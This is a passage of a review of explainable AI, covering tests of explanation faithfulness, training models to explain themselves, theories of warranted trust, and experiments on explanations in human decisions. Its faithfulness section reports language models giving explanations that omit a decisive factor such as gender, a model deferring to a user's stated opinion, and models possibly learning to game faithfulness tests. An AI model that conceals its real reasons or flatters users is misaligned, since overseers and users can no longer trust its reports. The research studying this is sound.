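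These tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is often false. Under the bank's "A or B" rule from the previous section, SHAP gives half the credit to the debt and half to the missed payment, but removing either one alone doesn't change the decision. A test that removed one input at a time would rate the explanation as unfaithful even though the credits are exact.

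Language models pose further difficulties. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also still classify a review as positive after researchers have deleted every word that expressed an opinion. That could mean the explanation wrongly attributed the classification to those words. But text with missing words also differs from the model's usual input, and the model may respond by guessing from general knowledge or refusing to answer.

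In another approach, researchers insert a cue into the input, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does and the explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation has left out a cause. This is strong evidence of unfaithfulness, but the test can provide it only when the cue changes the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this happens less often as models improve. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the cues reliably and that Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores the cue passes the test, but its explanations of other answers could still be false.

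### Randomising the model

A second kind of test changes the model and leaves the input alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way. These maps mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing the network had learned remained. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as this happens.

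The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed as the model's layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a bird after several layers had become random. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. They were plausible because people expect a bird classifier to base its answer on the bird. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

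Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Failing this test is informative, but passing it shows only that an explanation responds to the weights, not that it describes them correctly. Whether a method fails can also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right area to mark was known, and Guided Backpropagation passed. In a picture with only one object, a good map and a useless one may both mark that object because there is nothing else to mark.

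The test is also of little use for explanations that a language model writes about itself. A network with random weights produces gibberish, so its "explanation" would always differ from the trained model's.

### Predicting the model

A third approach is to ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability, a term Lipton used differently, for whether a person could work through a model's calculations by hand. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that explains that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

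The observer is often another model, since using people is slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to imitate another, with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. It also mentions the known problem that an explanation in words can give away the answer. An observer who reads "these symptoms point to heart disease" can name the model's diagnosis without learning how the model makes diagnoses.

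Mayne and colleagues avoid this by giving the observer the answer and asking about a different case. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer and has to predict what the first model will answer for a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

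NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, and 0 means they didn't help. A negative gain means the predictors would have done better without them.

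The result depends on which similar cases the researchers choose. Earlier methods tended to change one fact at a time, which could produce impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues mostly took existing records from datasets on health, income, employment and banking, and paired those that differed in no more than two facts. They also generated pairs of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They put the resulting 7,000 counterfactual questions to 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors.

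Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%. The smallest model had the lowest gain, but Gemma 3 4B, also fairly small, had the highest, and the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Gains varied more by subject. Averaged over the models, they were 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where several models' explanations made the predictions worse.

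Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could remove. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 36%, but Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would score only 78%.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The rate was about 7% for the most advanced models. These rates may overstate the harm, because they don't exclude cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

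GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations in a case where a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue straight ahead, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that when the numbers are equal, the car should not take active measures that kill people. When the men and women were swapped, that principle still required going straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died both times, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this pair of cases.

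The broader results don't support concealed social bias as the main cause of misleading explanations, although such examples suggest that models do conceal it. When models predicted income, their explanations were more often misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think most of the errors occur because complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

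### Self-explanations and outside explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, even if it didn't describe the model's own reasoning. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger.

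In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than three years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the second version of the case, she had a higher degree and had been in the job longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated each model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other's. An explanation written by a stronger outside model can draw on more knowledge of employment and still miss the fact that decided the other model's prediction.

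The source of this self-knowledge is uncertain. A model that writes a reasoning trace can draw on it when explaining its answer. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no trace, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may have some ability to observe their own processing or have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of outsiders, so the outsiders' explanations provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit. The outsiders had reached the same answer as the model, so they may have used similar criteria. But a high score doesn't by itself show that a model reported its own reasons.

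Being able to predict a model's outputs also doesn't establish what causes them. In the epilepsy example, suppose that patients with abnormal blood counts also tend to visit the doctor more often. An observer who believed the explanation about white blood cells would then predict many of the model's outputs correctly, even if the model actually relied on the number of days since the last visit. The observer would go wrong only when a patient didn't fit this pattern, as might happen with a healthy patient who had just had a routine appointment.

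The measure also does not test whether the explanation played any part in producing the answer. Mayne and colleagues leave that out deliberately, because they expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down and want explanations to be accurate even then. The measure is an average over cases in which the models had no evident reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how it relates to cases in which a model is trying to hide its reasoning.

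### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

A test of faithfulness can also serve as a training target. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with reasoning traces, using the following steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue in it, such as the user's opinion, and the same question without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace from the first version and predicts the answer to the second.
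3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to state how the cue affected the answer, trying up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and traces that misled the simulator less likely.

A model could game a simple version of this by attributing every answer to the cue. Hase and Potts therefore score the result as √(*r* × *s*), where *r* is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and *s* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues that were not used in training. Prompting models to reason faithfully worked much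 less well.

In one test question, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and asks whether this was wrong. In the cue, she adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model answered no both before and after training. Before training, it called the matter minor in its trace and did not attribute its answer to her opinion. After training, it argued in its trace that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then stated that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training made the model's deference visible but did not reduce it, and Hase and Potts did not intend the training to do so.

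The method helped much less on ordinary questions without cues, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better traces. The method also mostly failed with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

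Others have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. *Self-CTRL* proposes scoring an explanation by how well it helps an outside observer predict the model's behavior. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) rewarded models for disclosing the influence of inserted words and user opinions, and found that they can learn to do so.

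However, once a model is rewarded for doing well on a test of faithfulness, a good score on that test is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have learned to satisfy the test in some other way. Cheah looked for this and reports ruling it out. A stricter check is to see whether the training also helps on a different kind of test. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between questions with cues and ordinary questions.

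## When trust in an AI system is warranted

A faithful explanation is not enough to decide whether to act on a prediction, because it may accurately describe a process that leads to wrong answers. People also rely on many machines without any explanation, as airline passengers do on autopilots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on how people use such machines and advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

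### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches a system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short of them. Overtrust can cause accidents. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust wastes a system's benefits. In some paper mills, for example, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

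Lee and See also describe how finely trust can follow capability. Trust has good resolution if it changes substantially when capability does. It has poor resolution if someone trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Trust has high specificity if it follows the capability of a particular function, or of the system in a particular situation. For example, a doctor might trust a pneumonia score for most patients but not for asthmatics.

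Specific trust makes an imperfect system usable. In the studies that Lee and See review, people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large, constant error.

People can base their trust on a system's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Interpretability informs people about process, and outward transparency can inform them about performance and purpose. But people also respond to cues that have no obvious connection to capability. In a survey of over 1,400 people, respondents found websites more credible if they responded quickly, listed a physical address and showed photographs of the organisation.

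### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines warranted trust by what causes it, because a professional-looking screen might, by luck, give users exactly the right amount of trust.

On their account, people trust a system only if they see that its actions could harm them and accept that risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable in this way because a borrower with a good score might still default. Asking people in an experiment whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because a wrong answer would not harm them.

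People also trust a system to do something in particular, such as give accurate diagnoses, protect privacy or avoid discriminating by race. Jacovi and Miller call such a requirement a contract, and the obligation to meet it falls on the developer rather than the system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of meeting it, so an accurate system may be trustworthy about diagnoses but not about privacy.

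Even a contract to be correct is more complicated than it sounds. Jacovi and Miller imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right half the time. Users then learn from an explanation that it is more likely to be right about some groups of people than others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but users can now anticipate its mistakes and rely on it only for the groups on which it is more accurate.

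Trust in a contract is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a developer whose large budget pays for both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface is right that it is accurate, but the trust is unwarranted because it would persist if the model got worse. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes a patient who trusts an excellent doctor only because the doctor is a remote friend of the patient's sister-in-law. The patient gets good treatment, but could trust a bad doctor for the same reason.

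Jacovi and Miller distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match the user's prior views about good reasoning. The doctors on the pneumonia project had such views, which is why the asthma rule surprised them. Someone with no medical knowledge could have read the same rule and had no reason to accept or reject it, so a readable model does not guarantee intrinsic trust. A convincing but false explanation cannot provide it, because the user approves of a process that the system does not follow.

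Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be results on test cases, results in actual use or an expert's opinion. Extrinsic trust is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases that users will face, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the score measures the contract in question.

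To find out whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and Miller propose a test:

1. Measure how much users trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the users' trust again.

The amount that trust falls when a system is sabotaged indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If doctors trusted a sabotaged risk score as much as the original, their trust did not depend on the score's quality.

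But Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that trust can pass this test and still be at the wrong level. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, and doctors who used to accept all its advice now accept 90% of it. Their trust responded to the change but is still far too high. Users therefore need trust that is both warranted, meaning it has the right cause, and calibrated, meaning it is at the right level.

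### Trust or only reliance

Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, and that it is a category error to speak of trusting one. If a chair breaks, its owner may be annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed, because the chair had no intentions towards anyone. Critics also worry, as *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports, that calling AI trustworthy makes it seem human and can help companies look ethical without being so.

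Jacovi and Miller accept that AI systems have no real intentions, but they still use the word "trust" because users attribute intentions to AI. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, agree that this attribution often turns reliance into trust. That is a good reason for psychologists to study trust in AI, but it does not answer the philosophers' objection, because people can trust a machine even if trust is the wrong attitude to have towards it.

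The philosopher Philip Nickel has a better reply, which *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adopts. In his view, trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion over a question such as a diagnosis. A doctor who accepts its diagnosis without checking has handed over some judgement, which people don't do when they rely on a chair. This kind of trust doesn't require the machine to have good will.

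Nickel's account describes something people do with AI, but the critics are right that a machine with discretion has no obligations to anyone. If it fails, patients can complain only to the people who built it or chose to use it. Whether this is called trust makes little difference, though, to a doctor deciding whether to hand over a diagnosis. The doctor needs grounds for expecting the system to be right, and there is a long-running dispute over whether those grounds have to include an explanation.

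### The reliabilist argument

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that they do not. They defend a theory called computational reliabilism, using the example of "dose-AI", an imaginary black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Doctors need good grounds for believing a result before they act on it.
2. Doctors have good grounds for believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
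3. People can establish that an algorithm is reliable without knowing how it works inside.
4. Doctors can therefore have good grounds for believing the results of a black box without an explanation.

The second step comes from reliabilism, a general theory of knowledge. It implies that people with good eyesight are justified in believing what they see, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. To support the third step, Durán and Jongsma list four indicators of reliability. Developers can compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how they built it. Hospitals can look at the algorithm's history of successes and failures, and experts can judge its results. Doctors already use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

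Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations do not supply the missing grounds for trust. An explanation of a black box usually comes from another algorithm, such as one that draws a heat map over a scan. Doctors then need a reason to believe that the heat map is correct, and if the second algorithm is also opaque, they face the same problem again.

This regress is a problem for post-hoc explanations but much less so for models that people can read. Rudin's three-line list for predicting arrests needs no second algorithm to interpret it. Reliabilists can also stop the regress by arguing that if tests can show that an opaque diagnostic system is reliable, tests could in principle show the same of an opaque explanation method. The faithfulness tests in the previous section are meant to do this, though none is conclusive yet.

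Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about how far their theory, computational reliabilism, replaces transparency, by which they mean information about a system's workings. They write that more transparency is not always necessary, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) pointed this out. Durán and Jongsma's reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), called computational reliabilism "a genuine alternative to transparency", which fits their argument better.

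Their conclusion covers only what doctors are justified in believing. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The algorithm's reliability does not settle which of them is right.

Reliability also requires more than accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on over 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions, with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's output would not justify believing that someone is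 a criminal, however accurately it sorts photographs. His indicators of reliability therefore include scientific practice and scrutiny by a research community as well as technical performance.

The example supports Durán's claim that people can reject an algorithm without seeing inside it. However, it also shows that the third step of the argument requires a judgement about the network's process, at least in outline, because a scientist who rejects the network is judging that facial features are the wrong kind of evidence for criminality. Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanations could reach the same verdict by showing that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

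### Trust as relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi accept the reliabilist framework and ask what explanations could add to it. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. In its full form, the person also believes that the system is trustworthy, and this belief is what leads them to monitor it less. Such trust is justified and warranted if the person has good grounds for the belief and the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Ferrario and Loi describe four kinds of doctor:

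| | Monitors the AI little | Monitors the AI a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy | A trained doctor who has used it many times and knows its typical errors | A careful doctor who finds it useful but checks for obvious errors |
| Has no such belief | An enthusiast who has heard praise from colleagues or likes the interface | A sceptical newcomer who has never used it |

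Only the trained doctor has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi recommend. Explanations could increase this trust only by giving the doctor grounds for believing that the AI is reliable, and so for monitoring it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations provide grounds for either. Established tests, not explanations, measure how often a system is right. A doctor who studies the explanation of a suspicious result is also monitoring the AI, which is the opposite of trusting it. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but they must then test the improved model to justify trust in it.

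Explanations may increase the trust of patients, who depend on a doctor and an AI working together. Ferrario and Loi imagine an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a photograph shows skin cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. A heat map then shows that the AI based its answer on pixels far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation makes the doctor and the AI more reliable together, although the AI itself is no more reliable than before. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust AI fully.

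Ferrario and Loi's argument about the doctor's own trust depends partly on their definition of trust. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, a doctor who reads a model's reasoning and finds it sound gains intrinsic trust, even though reading it is a form of monitoring. Understanding can also justify less monitoring later. If doctors learn that a model misjudges asthmatics, and tests show it does well on everyone else, they can check only its results for asthmatics. In Ferrario and Loi's own example, the trained doctor formed his belief partly by discussing the AI's internal logic with its engineers.

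Ferrario and Loi's argument about patients depends on the empirical claim that explanations help doctors tell an AI's errors from its correct answers. The heat map helped the dermatologist because the AI happened to be relying on the wrong part of the image. If strange-looking heat maps also led him to reject correct diagnoses, he and the AI might do worse together than without the heat maps. Ferrario and Loi argue from first principles and call for experiments.

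### When conditions change

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a good track record is evidence of reliability, but that record covers only the places and times in which the system was used. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

Véliz and colleagues give an example of how a black-box algorithm can become unreliable over time. The algorithm helps judge how severe patients' cancers are. When a scan is unclear, it correctly treats living in a zip code with a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still diagnoses severe cancer in patients from that zip code, and some of them have unnecessary surgery.

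A hospital might miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the algorithm assesses 1,000 unclear scans a year, including 50 from the zip code, and labels all 50 severe. While the factory is open, it correctly classifies 45 of these and 855 of the others, which is 90% of each group. After the factory closes, only ten of the 50 patients have severe cancer, so accuracy for the zip code falls to 20%, but overall accuracy falls only to 86.5%. The hospital may not see even the small overall drop, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised controlled trials would reveal the overtreatment.

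An explanation that listed the zip code as a reason could prompt someone to question the diagnosis much sooner, but only if the explanation were faithful and the reader knew that the factory had closed. Documentation of the algorithm's inputs might prompt the same question without an explanation of each diagnosis.

Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, rather than as a track record. He could therefore reply that the algorithm was reliable while the factory was open, and that nobody should have assumed this would continue. This protects the definition, but the hospital still has to find out whether today's patients fall within the range, which the track record alone cannot establish. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma allow for further indicators, such as estimates of a system's uncertainty. These might help, but an algorithm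 that had learned to associate the zip code with severe cancer could give low uncertainty estimates for the patients it was getting wrong.

The pneumonia case is harder still for reliabilism, because using the model would have changed the conditions. Sending asthmatics home would have ended the intensive care that made its predictions for them accurate. A trial could have revealed the danger, but it would have put asthmatic patients at risk, whereas the doctors could recognise the danger by reading a rule. A record of reliable performance in tests can justify relying on a black box when conditions are stable and the tests cover them. Information about how the system works is most valuable in changing or untested conditions.

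### Measuring appropriate reliance

Experiments can test whether explanations help people use AI well, but asking users how much they trust a system is not enough. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust. They excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice. Counting how often users agree with an AI is also not enough, since they may agree with its mistakes.

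Researchers therefore have to separate the cases in which the AI is right from those in which it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user works through them with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user follows it | 60 | 72 |
| AI right, user rejects it (underreliance) | 20 | 8 |
| AI wrong, user rejects it | 10 | 4 |
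| AI wrong, user follows it (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Total cases of appropriate reliance | 70 | 76 |
| Share of the AI's errors caught | 50% | 20% |

With explanations, appropriate reliance rises from 70 cases to 76, but the user catches only four of the AI's 20 errors instead of ten. The total rises because the user follows the AI more often, 88 times instead of 70, and the AI is usually right. Someone who followed it every time would score 80 without catching any errors. Researchers who reported only the total could mistake greater compliance for better judgement.

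Whether the explanations left users better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They prevented 12 cases of underreliance, where the user rejects right advice, and added six of overreliance, where the user follows wrong advice. They did more harm than good if a case of overreliance is more than twice as harmful as a case of underreliance.

A more demanding standard is the ideal of a pair that outperforms both its members, which researchers call complementarity:

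error of the pair < min(error of the person, error of the AI)

If the 100 cases are yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the user with explanations is wrong 24 times, compared with 20 for the AI alone. The pair therefore fails this standard, no matter how well the user would have done alone.

The table also doesn't show how much the AI influenced the user, who might have reached many of the 72 right answers without it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) addresses this with a narrower definition, which counts reliance as appropriate if the user was wrong at first and switched to the AI's right answer, or was right at first and ignored its wrong one. To measure this, researchers have to record the user's answer before showing the AI's. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees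 and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure.

All these measures require knowing the right answers, so they evaluate past decisions, and a doctor cannot use them to decide whether to follow the AI on the next patient. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as one indicator of how reliable a person and an AI are together, alongside others such as whether performance stays stable when developers update the system. They also warn that an average can hide failures in subgroups. For example, a doctor and an AI could achieve complementarity across a whole hospital while overdiagnosing everyone who lives near the closed factory.

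## Whether explanations help people judge a predictive model's advice

Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who overrules an AI because a heat map shows that the AI's prediction was based on the wrong part of a photograph. Dozens of experiments have examined whether real people use explanations this way. In most, a predictive model classifies something, such as a scan or a product review, and a person sees its prediction and makes the final decision. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, but may also be a set of similar examples or a counterfactual.

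The standard experiment measures how well people do alone, with the AI's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans under each condition in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The predictions made a statistically significant difference, but the further gain from the heat maps could have been due to chance. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would have shown a six-point gain from explainable AI, although more than five of those points came from the predictions alone.

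To test whether explanations help people judge advice, a study must also include some advice that is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports gains from explained advice, but all the advice in that study was correct. Anything that persuaded people to follow it would have improved their accuracy, so the result cannot show that explanations help people catch errors.

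### The average effect on accuracy

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies, from 27 articles, that all measured how often people classified cases correctly. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one could affect their results in the next. Also excluded were studies in which people had to predict the model's output rather than the right answer.

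Since some tasks were harder than others, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

*d* = (average score with explained advice − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The third column below assumes a round figure of ten percentage points, so a difference of 0.5 standard deviations means five more correct answers in every 100. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with explained advice outscores a randomly chosen person in the comparison group, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the groups didn't differ, that chance would be 50%.

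| Explained advice compared with | Standardised difference (95% interval) | Extra correct answers per 100 | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 | 64% |
| Advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 | 53% |
| Advice alone, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.5 | 51% |

The people who received explanations also received predictions, so their moderate improvement over no help is weak evidence that explanations help. Compared with predictions alone, explanations added about one correct answer in 100. A doctor would not notice a difference that small, though it could matter across millions of decisions if it is real.

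The benefit of adding explanations to a model's advice may be even smaller than the overall estimate. Haag rated the studies with a standard checklist for flaws such as poorly documented random assignment. The benefit over advice alone was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure is not statistically significant, and the low-risk studies are compatible with a gain of one or two correct answers in 100, no gain, or slight harm. When Haag removed only the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

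An average close to zero could hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Chance could account for about half the variation between results, and five unusual results accounted for most of the rest. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions scored 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. But the interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so the types may differ in ways these studies were too small to detect. Users' preferences don't show which type makes their judgments more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactuals beat two kinds of feature attribution on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these are not measures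 of accuracy.

Haag's method may understate the benefit of explanations, because some groups that got no explanations saw a confidence score beside each prediction, which may also have helped them. Most of the explanations were post-hoc, so the results are weak evidence about models that people can read directly, such as Rudin's rule lists. Overall accuracy also does not measure whether people caught more of the AI's errors.

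### More trust without much better decisions

Explanations are more clearly associated with trust than with accuracy. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and its users' trust, which they call moderate in some places and weak in others. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment where half the participants saw explanations, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's figure for accuracy. This comparison is rough because the studies measured trust in very different ways, and a correlation alone does not show that explanations caused the trust.

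People's trust in a model can rise without their decisions improving much, partly because trust is only loosely related to how much they rely on the model's advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 298 people to judge from students' records whether each student would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. The correlation between how much participants said they trusted the AI and how often they agreed with it was only 0.25. An explanation could therefore increase people's trust in a system while changing few of their decisions. If it does change them, people may accept more right advice but also more wrong advice, which leaves their accuracy about the same.

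### What happens when the advice is wrong

By 2020, several studies had reported that people became more accurate when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together in the recent studies they examined. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%. Participants could have improved just by deferring to the AI more often, so their higher scores did not show that they knew when to defer.

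Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually the words that LIME identified as influential. For logic questions, it was a short written argument adapted from a preparation book. Participants earned money for right answers, and on the reviews they could earn a bonus only by beating the AI.

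On all three tasks, people helped by the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but explanations did not add to this benefit. On beer reviews, the average scores were 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, 89% for people who saw its recommendation and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw the highlighted words. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so average scores changed little. On book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily spot its mistakes there.

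When one of the researchers chose the passages to highlight instead of the software, participants found the explanations more useful but were not significantly more accurate. Few participants said they used explanations in the way the designers hoped. Of the 409 who described how they used the AI, 29 mentioned using the explanations to read faster and only 17 to check the AI's reasoning.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely think about each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They tested whether "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick decisions, would make people think harder. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters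 of the time and otherwise failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates in the picture.

Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or press a button to ask for the advice.

| Participants who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
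| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

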